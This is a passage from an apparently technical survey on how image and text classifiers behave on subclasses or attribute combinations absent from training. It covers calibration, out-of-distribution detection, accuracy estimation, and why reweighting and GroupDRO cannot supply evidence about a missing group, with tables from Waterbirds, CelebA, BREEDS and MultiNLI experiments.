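| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

Confidence fell more under corruption on every dataset, so the loss of accuracy can't explain the whole effect. Su and colleagues conclude that the model responds to visible degradation but does not detect new subclasses. One plausible reason is that blur and noise weaken the features of every superclass, so no superclass gets a high score. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal still has clear features, such as fur and pointed ears, which can produce a high score for the wrong superclass.

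The network is still clearly overconfident on corrupted images, though, because its confidence dropped by 17 points while its accuracy dropped by an average of about 28 points on these four datasets. In relative terms, the contrast is smallest on Nonliving-26. The iNaturalist-25 figure rests on only three corruptions, because most corruptions lowered accuracy too much even at the lowest severity. The researchers ran this comparison only on ResNet-50.

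### Recalibration on seen subclasses

Developers often correct overconfidence after training by adjusting the scores from which the network calculates its probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides all the scores by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, but never changes which superclass comes first. *Vector scaling* is more flexible and adjusts each superclass's score separately. Su and colleagues fitted both on held-out images of seen subclasses, since a developer would have no labelled images of unseen ones. These are the resulting calibration errors for ResNet-50:

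| Dataset | No correction, seen / unseen | Temperature, seen / unseen | Vector, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 / 21.7 | 1.4 / 17.8 | 1.0 / 16.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.5 / 27.6 | 2.2 / 19.6 | 3.7 / 25.3 |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4 / 26.5 | 1.6 / 18.7 | 3.4 / 25.0 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 10.3 / 19.3 | 1.4 / 8.3 | 4.8 / 12.5 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on unseen subclasses by 18% to 57%, but the error was still far higher than on seen ones. The remaining calibration gap ranged from 3.3 to 19.4 points across the five networks. Vector scaling did worse than temperature scaling on three of the four datasets. The researchers suggest that it overfits the images used to fit it, which is consistent with its higher error on new images of seen subclasses in those three datasets.

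On ImageNet-25, this correction transfers poorly because the network was already nearly calibrated on seen subclasses, so the best temperature for them was only 1.2. When the researchers instead fitted a temperature on labelled images of the unseen subclasses, the best values were about 2 to 3, and calibration error on those subclasses fell to between 2 and 5 points. Rescaling the logits can therefore remove most of the overconfidence, but a developer would not have the labels needed to fit this temperature. The developer would also need to know which images to apply it to, because applying it to seen subclasses made the network underconfident and raised its calibration error on them to about 10 points.

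There is little reason to expect temperature scaling to restore the ranking of correct above incorrect predictions, because it does not identify which predictions are wrong. Su and colleagues add that no temperature can improve this ranking, which is only approximately true. With more than two classes, changing the temperature can alter the order of two images' confidences, because the new confidences also depend on how the remaining probability was spread over the other classes.

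### Detecting unseen subclasses

If a score could identify images of unseen subclasses, a system could lower its confidence only on those images. Su and colleagues tried three standard scores from research on out-of-distribution detection. The first is the confidence itself, with low confidence treated as a sign that the subclass is unseen. The second, the energy score, combines the network's raw outputs for all superclasses before they are converted to probabilities. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre, relative to how much features normally vary in that direction.

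They again used the AUROC, here the probability that a random unseen-subclass image is scored as more novel than a random seen-subclass image. For ResNet-50, confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 on ImageNet-25 and Living-17, 0.74 on Nonliving-26 and 0.56 on iNaturalist-25, and the energy score had similar values. These values are too low to be of much use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of seen-subclass images, confidence identified only 12% to 16% of unseen-subclass images on the first three datasets and 6% on iNaturalist-25.

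Networks make more errors on unseen subclasses, and errors tend to have lower confidence, so these scores might reflect errors rather than novelty. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only images the network classified correctly. The AUROC fell by at most 0.04, so the scores respond to novelty, but weakly.

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on all four datasets, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47. Su and colleagues attribute this to training on superclass labels alone, which rewards a network for separating dogs from wolves but not bloodhounds from Pekinese. The features of all dogs therefore collapse into one cluster, and a papillon that shares these features looks no more novel than a bloodhound.

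This explains a value near 0.5, but not one consistently below 0.5, which requires unseen subclasses to lie slightly closer to the class centres than seen ones. The length of the feature vector may be part of the reason. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) identifies this length as a strong confounder that makes detectors of this kind less accurate. If unfamiliar animals activate the network's features more weakly, their vectors would be shorter and could end up closer to the centres. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation.

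### The effect of a pretrained backbone

In another experiment, they replaced the ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet-25 with one pretrained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. They kept its features fixed and trained only a new last layer to predict the 25 superclasses. The unseen subclasses in ImageNet-25 were not among the pretraining classes either.

| Measure on ImageNet-25 | From scratch | Pretrained |
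|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Confidence gap | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Calibration gap | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Pretraining reduced the calibration gap by a third, mostly because confidence fell further on unseen subclasses. The Mahalanobis distance improved greatly. This improvement supports the collapsed-features explanation, since a network that has learned to distinguish a thousand classes must keep many subclasses separate.

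Pretraining also removed most of the difference between unseen subclasses and corrupted images. For the network trained from scratch, the ratio of the confidence gap to the accuracy gap was 0.37 on unseen subclasses and 0.76 under corruption. For the pretrained network, the ratios were 0.52 and 0.56. (The matched comparison above implies a ratio of about 0.61 for corruption, so the researchers evidently calculated the 0.76 differently.) The finding that networks respond much less to new subclasses than to corruption may therefore apply mainly to networks trained from scratch on superclass labels, which few developers would use.

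The pretrained network differs in that it was trained on finer labels, more classes and more images, and its features stayed fixed afterwards. A separate control suggests that the finer labels and fixed features matter less. Without using outside data, Su and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the seen subclasses of CIFAR-100 and the two BREEDS tasks, then fixed the features and trained a last layer to predict superclasses. This changed the calibration gap by less than half a point for ResNet-50 and by at most 5.4 points for any network. The wider range of images in ImageNet-1K is therefore a more likely cause of the improvement, though the two controls used different datasets.

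### The number of seen subclasses

The losses vary greatly between superclasses. Su and colleagues use only ImageNet-25 to study how the losses relate to the number of seen subclasses, because in that dataset the number ranges from one for "fungus" to 117 for "dog".

| Superclass | Seen subclasses | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Calibration error, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7 → 96.0 | 1.4 → 2.2 |
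| Bird | 34 | 97.7 → 91.3 | 1.5 → 3.5 |
| Fish | 11 | 94.3 → 81.3 | 1.4 → 7.0 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3 → 49.7 | 2.9 → 27.5 |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0 → 5.3 | 2.1 → 80.6 |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9 → 17.3 | 17.2 → 56.3 |

Overconfidence on unseen subclasses was generally lower in superclasses with more seen subclasses (rank correlation −0.82). In a regression that included both the number of seen subclasses and accuracy on them, only the number predicted overconfidence, so the pattern does not arise simply because superclasses with few seen subclasses are harder. Neither the spread of the features nor the gap between the top superclass and the next had any predictive value.

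The number of seen subclasses is less useful for predicting the result on any single superclass. "Fish" and "vegetable" both have 11 seen subclasses, but accuracy fell by 13 points on one and 44 on the other. "Big cat" had the worst result even though three other superclasses had fewer seen subclasses. The task also has a separate "cat" superclass, and many of the errors may have been big cats classified as "cat".

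The correlation can't show that variety itself reduces overconfidence. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of images per class, so a superclass with more seen subclasses also has more training images. Dogs make up about 30% of the training data, and a network trained on so many dogs may favour the label "dog" for images it can't classify confidently, which would raise accuracy on unseen breeds.

Su and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 on the same dataset with one, two, three or four seen subclasses per superclass, keeping the number of training images per superclass fixed.

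| Seen subclasses per superclass | Accuracy on seen | Accuracy on unseen | Calibration error on unseen | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 26.1% | 32.5 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 35.9% | 32.2 | 28.9 |
| 3 | 85.6% | 44.4% | 27.8 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 85.8% | 45.8% | 25.8 | 22.6 |

This is much better evidence that variety matters, because the number of images can't account for the improvement. More variety raised accuracy on unseen subclasses by almost 20 points. It also raised mean confidence on them, estimated as accuracy plus calibration error, from about 59% to 72%. Because accuracy rose more than confidence, the calibration gap shrank, though by less than accuracy improved.

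The experiment stops at four subclasses per superclass, far below the range in which dogs and birds did well. The researchers report one run at each setting, so the choice of subclasses could have affected the results. Five of the 25 superclasses have fewer than four seen subclasses in total, so unless the researchers left these out, the last setting can't have provided four for every superclass.

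The mild losses on iNaturalist-25 fit the same explanation. Its superclasses have an average of 137 seen subclasses, compared with two in the BREEDS tasks, although each species has only 50 training images. But randomly splitting the species in an order also leaves many unseen species with a close relative in the training data, often in the same genus. Because the datasets differ in both the number of seen subclasses and their similarity to the unseen ones, comparing them can't separate the two effects. Grouping the unseen species by their distance from the nearest seen relative would help separate them.

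### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

Researchers had come across the same problem earlier, while trying to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence. It needs labelled images from the source and unlabelled images from the target, and has three steps:

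1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out source images, for example 10%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that exactly 10% of those source images fall below.
3. Apply the same threshold to the target images. If 25% of them fall below it, the estimated error rate is 25%.

The best version replaces confidence with negative entropy, which is high when the probabilities are concentrated on a few superclasses.

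Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled target images without assumptions about how source and target differ. The same images are compatible with many sets of labels, and the classifier's accuracy depends on which set is the right one. A common assumption is that the correct label for a given image stays the same and that the source covers every kind of image in the target. The second part fails when a subclass is absent from training.

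On BREEDS, their estimates were worse for unseen subclasses. The table gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures are from their tests with DenseNet-121. The last two are from *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023), which compared thresholded confidence with a newer method using ResNet-50. The averages include corrupted versions of the images, so they don't measure only the effect of new subclasses.

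| Task | Thresholded confidence, seen (DenseNet-121) | Thresholded confidence, unseen (DenseNet-121) | Thresholded confidence, unseen (ResNet-50) | Optimal transport, unseen (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | – | – |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 10.5 |

The second study's Living-17 entries are missing because its published baseline figures for Living-17 are identical to those for Entity-13, which is probably a copying error.

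Thresholded confidence still estimated accuracy much better than average confidence, which was off by 22 to 30 points on unseen subclasses. The calibration results explain why both methods tend to overestimate accuracy. If confidence stays high on unseen subclasses, too few images fall below the threshold, and the estimated error rate is too low. Lu and colleagues found cases on Nonliving-26 in which thresholded confidence gave an estimated error rate of about 10% when the true rate was close to 100%.

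Their own method also assumes that each class is as common in the target as in the source. In Living-17, for example, each superclass makes up about 6% of the images. If a classifier labels 10% of the images "dog", at least 4% of the images must have the wrong label, however high the confidence. The method assigns labels to the images in the correct proportions, keeping the labels as close as possible overall to the classifier's probabilities. The estimated error rate is the share of images whose assigned label is far from those probabilities.

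BREEDS suits the assumption that class proportions stay the same, because every superclass has the same number of subclasses in source and target. The optimal transport method can fail badly when those proportions change. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimation methods on the worst group of Waterbirds, which is rare in training but not absent. The thresholded version of optimal transport ranked the classifiers almost in reverse order of accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.88. That group contains only waterbirds, so the class proportions the method assumed were completely wrong, which is a likely reason for the failure.

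Other methods give up some precision to avoid overestimating accuracy. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, built on a technique that trains a second classifier to agree with the first on the source but disagree with it as much as possible on the target. The amount of disagreement gives a cautious upper limit on the first classifier's error. In pooled results from several datasets, including all four BREEDS tasks, thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases and their method in 7%, for classifiers trained without methods that align source and target features. But their method's estimates were off by 11.9 points on average, compared with 6.6 for thresholded confidence.

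Some papers report much better results on BREEDS, but for an easier problem. *MANO* (2024) calculates a score from the size of a network's outputs, and the score explains more than 96% of the variation in accuracy on each BREEDS task. The variation is across differently corrupted versions of the test images, so the result shows that the score tracks the effect of corruption, not that it can estimate how much accuracy fell because the subclasses were new.

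An experiment by Garg and colleagues suggests that these are separate problems. They estimated accuracy on unseen subclasses by subtracting the drop in confidence from source accuracy. For the ResNet-50 on Living-17 described earlier, this would give about 80%, when the true accuracy was 57%. They then fitted a line to results on corrupted images of seen subclasses and used it to correct the estimates for unseen ones. The correction removed less than half of the average error on Living-17, which fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points.

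## Why reweighting cannot supply evidence about an absent group

When a classifier does badly on a rare group, the usual remedy is reweighting, which makes the group's examples count for more during training. Sagawa and colleagues did this on Waterbirds by drawing images from all four groups equally often, which raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%, with hyperparameters tuned in both cases. An absent group has no examples to reweight, but reweighting the other groups can still raise or lower the model's accuracy on it.

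### The importance-weighting identity

Suppose a developer wants a low average loss on the target but has labelled examples only from the source. Write L_g for the model's average loss on group g, and α_g and β_g for the group's shares of the source and the target. Then:

target loss = Σ β_g × L_g = Σ α_g × (β_g / α_g) × L_g

The right-hand side is an average over the source in which each example of group g is weighted by β_g / α_g, the importance weight. A developer who knows both sets of shares can therefore minimize the target loss using only source examples.

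The second step divides by α_g, so it is valid only if α_g is above zero for every group with β_g above zero, meaning that the support of the source must include the support of the target. If α_g is zero, the weight is undefined, and replacing it with another number doesn't help, because that number is multiplied by α_g and the group still contributes zero.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four cases: the source and target supports match, the source support is wider, the target support is wider, or the two partly overlap. Importance weighting handles the first two cases and may fail in the others. The published Waterbirds dataset belongs to the first case, but removing waterbirds on land from training moves it to the third. The BREEDS tasks are more extreme than any of the four, since their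 source and target share no subclasses.

Balancing the four groups of Waterbirds means setting every β to 1/4. Each waterbird on land then has a weight of (1/4) / (56/4,795), or about 21.4. The table also gives the weights for balancing the other three groups when waterbirds on land are absent.

| Group | Training images | Weight, four groups | Weight, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
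| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | – |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

When the four groups are weighted equally, the 56 waterbirds on land together count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Smaller groups need larger weights, so if training had only a single photograph of a waterbird on land, its weight would be about 1,185. The weighted loss would still equal the target loss on average over possible training sets, but a quarter of it would depend on that photograph. With no such photograph, the developer can only balance the other three groups.

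Fang and colleagues extend importance weighting to cases where it fails, but their method needs labelled validation data from the target distribution. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of a dataset, separates the validation examples that the training data cover from those they don't. The method applies importance weighting to the first group and adds an ordinary loss on the second. The information about the group absent from training therefore comes from labelled examples of it, which the developer must already have.

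### GroupDRO

Balancing requires the developer to choose the target shares in advance. Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: max over g in G of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and G for the set of groups. This is the same as preparing for the worst possible target shares, which put all the weight on that group.

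The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. It draws an example from a random group and computes the loss.
2. It multiplies that group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to one.
3. It updates the model on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Groups with high losses therefore gain influence as training goes on. With the same tuning as above, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI it reached 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 64.8% for balancing.

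In practice, L_g is an average over the training examples of group g, so the maximum covers only groups that have examples. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, G has three members, and the "worst group" is the worst of those three.

Sagawa and colleagues refined the method to put more emphasis on small groups by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. In one comparison on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. But the added term depends only on the group's size, so for an empty group it would be infinite for every model and couldn't favour one over another.

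### Two rules that no weighting can separate

Suppose the training data contains no waterbirds on land, and consider two rules a network might learn. The shape rule predicts "waterbird" whenever the bird is shaped like a waterbird. The shape-and-background rule predicts "waterbird" only if the bird has that shape and the background is water.

| Group | In training | Shape rule | Shape-and-background rule |
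|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Yes | Right | Right |
| Landbird on water | Yes | Right | Right |
| Waterbird on water | Yes | Right | Right |
| Waterbird on land | No | Right | Wrong |

The two rules make the same prediction on every training image. If they also make it with the same confidence, their losses on each of the three remaining groups are equal, so no weighting of those groups can favor one rule over the other. GroupDRO can't either, because it minimizes the highest group loss, which is also equal. The same is true of weights on individual images, including negative weights. Yet worst-group accuracy on the test is 100% for the shape rule and 0% for the other.

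The 56 waterbirds on land would have ruled out the shape-and-background rule, which misclassifies all of them. Those errors lower its accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on the original training data and by 25 points on the balanced data. Reweighting can make a few examples count for much more, but it needs at least some examples from the group.

Even without those 56 images, reweighting can increase the penalty on a rule that misclassifies a remaining group. A rule that uses only the background misclassifies the 184 landbirds on water, which make up 3.9% of the remaining images but a third of the total weight once the three groups are balanced.

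The same reasoning applies to unseen subclasses. A network trained on bloodhounds and Pekinese could learn to recognize dogs in general, or only dogs that resemble one of those two breeds. Both rules would fit the training data equally well, however the breeds were weighted.

### Indirect effects of the weights

Many networks fit the same training data, and the weights can influence which one training reaches. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) argues that within a limited number of training steps, good weights bring a network closer to a solution that generalizes well. But its error bound assumes that the source and target distributions have the same support, so it doesn't apply to an absent group.

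Sagawa and colleagues found that the weights matter little if a network fits every training image, because its loss is then close to zero on every group. One of their datasets was CelebA, celebrity photographs in which the class is blond or non-blond hair and the attribute is gender. With standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A strong penalty on large parameters, which keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, lowered ERM to 37.8% but raised GroupDRO to 86.7%. These results are for rare groups, but they suggest that any indirect effect on an absent group also depends on training settings such as this penalty.

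Balancing the three groups that remain in Waterbirds reduces the share of water-background images that show a waterbird from 85% to 50%. The network then has to use the bird itself to classify images on water, which could make it rely more on shape on all backgrounds. But every land background in the training data still comes with a landbird, so balancing does nothing to discourage the network from using land as a sign of a landbird. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

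### Balancing in a comparison of 20 methods

Yang and colleagues tested balancing in their comparison of 20 training methods. They divided each network into its features and its last layer, and balanced the training of one or the other by resampling or weighting. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, for datasets grouped by their dominant type of shift.

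| What they balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helped greatly with spurious correlations and class imbalance, where every group has training examples. It didn't help with attribute generalization, the type of shift that includes groups absent from training. Yang and colleagues conclude that methods up to 2023 had made no progress on it.

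The support condition predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the three datasets behind the last column, Living-17 and ImageNetBG, have no attribute labels, so the methods balance classes instead. The classes in both datasets are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing.

On Living-17, ERM and three reweighting methods (ReWeight, SqrtReWeight and CBLoss) all have a worst-group accuracy of 27.7%, with the same standard deviation of 1.1 points. The training set has 39,780 images, with 2,340 in each of 17 classes. All three methods calculate weights from class sizes, so every image gets the same weight and the methods reduce to ERM. They also tie with ERM on ImageNetBG, at 76.8%.

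A fourth method, balanced softmax, adjusts each class's score by the class's size. When all classes are the same size, it adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it should match ERM too. It scored 28.6% on Living-17 and 76.1% on ImageNetBG, so differences of about a point probably mean nothing.

The best result on Living-17, 33.1%, came from a method that retrains the last layer with class weights. Those weights are all equal, so the gain must come from the retraining.

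Of the three datasets, reweighting by class has an effect only on NICO++, where ReWeight did worse than ERM (25.0% against 35.0%). The best method on NICO++ reached 38.0%, but it retrains the last layer on validation images. The validation set includes the 23 combinations of object and context that are missing from training, so this method uses labelled examples of the absent groups.

### Leaving one group out

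Mahajan and colleagues tested absent groups more directly by removing one group from a dataset's training and validation data and leaving the test data unchanged. They repeated this for each group in the dataset and averaged the worst-group accuracies across these runs.

Removing the group from the validation data matters because developers use those data to choose settings such as the learning rate. If the data included waterbirds on land, a developer could compare several trained networks on those images and keep one that had learned the shape rule. Mahajan and colleagues instead chose among five random settings by average accuracy on the remaining groups. They started from pretrained networks and ran each experiment three times.

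Besides ERM and GroupDRO, they tested two kinds of logit adjustment, logit correction and supervised logit adjustment. During training, these methods add to each class's score the logarithm of that class's share among training examples with the same attribute value. For images with water backgrounds in the full Waterbirds dataset, the shares are 85% for waterbirds and 15% for landbirds. Because the added terms already account for the correlation between background and class, learning it lowers the training loss less. At test time, the network makes its predictions without these terms.

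Each cell of the table gives worst-group accuracy with all groups present, followed by the average with one group absent. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors. CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic online comments that mention various demographic groups.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | Logit correction | Supervised logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3 → 43.0 | 87.3 → 42.3 | 88.7 → 75.5 | 89.7 → 77.3 |
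| CelebA | 52.0 → 39.0 | 91.0 → 67.8 | 90.0 → 57.4 | 86.7 → 57.4 |
| MetaShift | 63.0 → 60.5 | 80.7 → 63.8 | 80.0 → 68.2 | 80.0 → 63.0 |
| MultiNLI | 68.0 → 7.5 | 57.0 → 34.3 | 74.3 → 54.3 | 71.7 → 55.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 → 55.9 | 64.7 → 61.6 | 67.3 → 65.7 | 66.3 → 65.6 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 → 35.3 | 33.7 → 36.7 | 35.3 → 35.3 | 35.3 → 33.0 |

The NICO++ row instead shows only the effect of removing 23 combinations from the validation data, since the training data lack them in both cases.

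GroupDRO lost its entire advantage over ERM on Waterbirds. It also lost accuracy on CelebA but stayed well ahead of ERM there (67.8% against 39.0%). The two logit-adjustment methods did much better than GroupDRO on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but worse on CelebA.

Three other methods did badly on Waterbirds when a group was absent from training. Invariant risk minimization, which trains a model to learn features that work with the same last layer in every group, averaged 28.7%. Risk extrapolation, which extends GroupDRO to negative weights, fell from 84.3% to 45.6%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, averaged 52.2%. Mahajan and colleagues' own method, compositional risk minimization (CRM), had the highest average on all six datasets, but it relies on an extra assumption about how attributes combine.

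#### Results by removed group

The averages hide large differences, which depend on the group removed.

| Dataset | Removed group | Images removed | ERM | GroupDRO | Logit correction | Supervised logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 67.0 | 59.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 28.0 | 11.7 | 72.0 | 78.7 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 38.3 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
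| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 38.7 | 31.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 37.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 86.7 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 4.0 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 27.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 54.7 |

GroupDRO did 29 points better than ERM when training excluded waterbirds on land, but 16 points worse when it excluded landbirds on water. The weights therefore had a large indirect effect on Waterbirds, and its direction depended on the missing group. Some of these figures are noisy, with a standard error for GroupDRO of 9.2 points without waterbirds on water and 4.6 without landbirds on water.

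The proportions of the remaining groups don't determine whether GroupDRO raises or lowers worst-group accuracy. Removing landbirds on water from Waterbirds leaves 76% landbirds on land, 23% waterbirds on water and 1.2% waterbirds on land. Removing non-blond women from CelebA leaves 73% non-blond men, 25% blond women and 1.5% blond men. In both cases, only the smallest group contradicts a rule that predicts the class from background or gender alone. GroupDRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 28.0% to 11.7% on Waterbirds but raised it from 37.7% to 75.0% on CelebA.

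One difference is that the smallest group has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. A network can more easily memorize 56 images without learning what the birds in them have in common. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GroupDRO reached 87.3% with the same 56 images when landbirds on water were also present.

Removing a group can even make the task easier. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 52.0% with all groups present and 86.7% when non-blond men were removed from training. In the full training data, 98% of the men have non-blond hair, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut to predict hair color. Without non-blond men, all the men in training are blond, but they make up only 1.4% of the images, so gender does little to help ERM fit the data. GroupDRO can give this small group much more weight, which may be why it did worse than ERM (72.7%). An average over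 removed groups therefore mixes removals that create a misleading correlation with removals that weaken one.

Logit adjustment may do well on Waterbirds because of how it treats a share of zero. If waterbirds on land are absent from training, the waterbird share among land images is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. If that value is used literally, the adjusted probability of "landbird" is 1 for every land image whatever the network outputs, so those images contribute nothing to the loss. The network then learns to tell the birds apart only from images on water, where the background doesn't distinguish them. Using the background therefore no longer reduces the loss, but the network still has no evidence about waterbirds on land.

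The CelebA results fit this explanation less well. Removing either group of women should give similar results, because the network would have to learn hair colour from the men alone in both cases. But logit correction reached 82.3% without non-blond women and only 21.0% without blond women.

#### Complete failures on MultiNLI

MultiNLI comes closest to the extreme case in the two-rule argument. When Mahajan and colleagues removed a group of sentence pairs without a negation word, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 1.7% if the removed pairs were neutral and 0.0% if they were contradictions or entailments. When they removed a group with a negation word, worst-group accuracy was between 57.3% and 74.0%.

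The zeros probably belong to the absent groups. In the test of contradictions, GroupDRO's accuracy averaged over all six groups was 67.7%. If one group is at zero, the other five must average about 81%, slightly above the 78.0% average over six groups when none is absent. So the network apparently misclassified every example from the absent group while remaining accurate on all the groups it had trained on. Every contradiction left in training contained a negation word, so a rule that required such a word to predict contradiction would fit them perfectly.

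Logit correction reached 47.3% in this case and supervised logit adjustment reached 58.3%, so the failure was avoidable. The two-rule argument shows only that the training loss can't rule out failure.

The problem got worse when Mahajan and colleagues also labelled CelebA images for glasses, hats and earrings, which gave 32 groups. With one group absent, ERM averaged 0.9%, GroupDRO 11.2% and the logit-adjustment methods 33% to 34%. But ERM and GroupDRO scored 0.0% even with no group removed, so the missing group can't be the main reason for their low scores.

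### Letting each group's distribution move

GroupDRO assumes that each group has the same distribution in training and test. Its ambiguity set, the set of target distributions it is designed to handle, contains every mixture of the training groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) relaxes this assumption by also letting each group's distribution change by a limited amount before the groups are mixed.

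The method measures changes in the features that a network passes to its last layer. The features of each example in group g can move by up to ε/√n_g, where ε is a constant, while the label stays the same. Features in small groups can move further, because a few examples are less likely to represent a whole group. During training, the method moves each example's features one step in the direction that most increases the loss, and pulls them back if they pass this limit. It then updates the group weights and the network much as GroupDRO does.

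This goes beyond reweighting, because the network has to classify features that no training image produced. Jo and colleagues chose a Wasserstein distance for this reason. Other common measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, allow only new weights on the observed examples.

They tested the method by changing the images in the smallest group between training and test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in the test. The third dataset consists of handwritten digits in red or green, and the digits in the smallest group were upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in the test. The table gives worst-group accuracy without and with these changes.

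| Dataset | GroupDRO | Hierarchical ambiguity sets |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 94.1 → 91.7 | 95.1 → 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 → 59.8 | 90.4 → 72.1 |
| Coloured digits | 73.1 → 65.9 | 73.6 → 71.8 |

The first Waterbirds figure in each cell comes from a corrected version of the dataset. The original version mislabels three land species, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. On the digits, a classifier's expected accuracy is at most about 75%, because the dataset's creators flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

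The new method lost less accuracy than GroupDRO on all three datasets, though GroupDRO's result on the changed digits varies by 8.2 points between runs. On CelebA the new method still lost 18 points, but that estimate probably comes from a small number of images, since few blond men in the dataset wear glasses.

The Waterbirds test can also count as an unseen combination if we divide waterbirds more finely. The training set has seabirds on water and waterfowl on land, but no seabirds on land. GroupDRO lost only 2.4 points in this test, and a likely reason is that the waterfowl on land already contradict the shape-and-background rule. When Mahajan and colleagues removed all the waterbirds on land, GroupDRO reached only 67.0%, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

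With a whole group absent, the method could in principle separate the two rules. If the features of waterbirds on water could move far enough to resemble those of waterbirds on land, the shape-and-background rule would misclassify them, which would raise its training loss. But the allowed distance shrinks as a group grows. For the 1,057 waterbirds on water, it is less than a quarter of what it would be for a group of 56. The features can also move in any direction, so a distance large enough to change the background might also be large enough to turn a waterbird into a landbird while the label stayed "waterbird".

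Any information about the absent group would therefore come from the assumption that features within the chosen distance share a label. Jo and colleagues don't claim to cover this case. They describe their method as adapting to new group frequencies "without introducing entirely new groups", and all three tests keep some examples of the smallest group in training.

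## How held-out attribute combinations are chosen and graded by difficulty

Waterbirds has only four combinations of bird type and background, so researchers have little to decide beyond which one to remove. For datasets with more attributes, or more values per attribute, they must decide how many combinations to withhold, which ones, and how much each should have in common with the training data. Tests of compositional generalization (correct prediction on unseen combinations of familiar values) can therefore differ greatly in difficulty from one paper to another.

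### Ways of withholding combinations

With two attributes, the possible combinations form a grid, with a row for each value of one attribute and a column for each value of the other. A third attribute turns the grid into a cube. To withhold a combination, researchers remove every image in its cell from the training data. They keep at least one other cell in the same row and one in the same column, so that both values still occur in training. These are the main ways of choosing the cells, with a five-by-five grid as an example:

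| Design | Cells withheld out of 25 | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 1 | Two values each lack one partner |
| One cell per row and column | 5 | Every value lacks one partner |
| Random share | Any number | The gaps are scattered |
| Corner block | 4, for a 2 × 2 corner | The gaps are next to each other |
| Two seen partners per value | 15 | Every value is equally common but has few partners |

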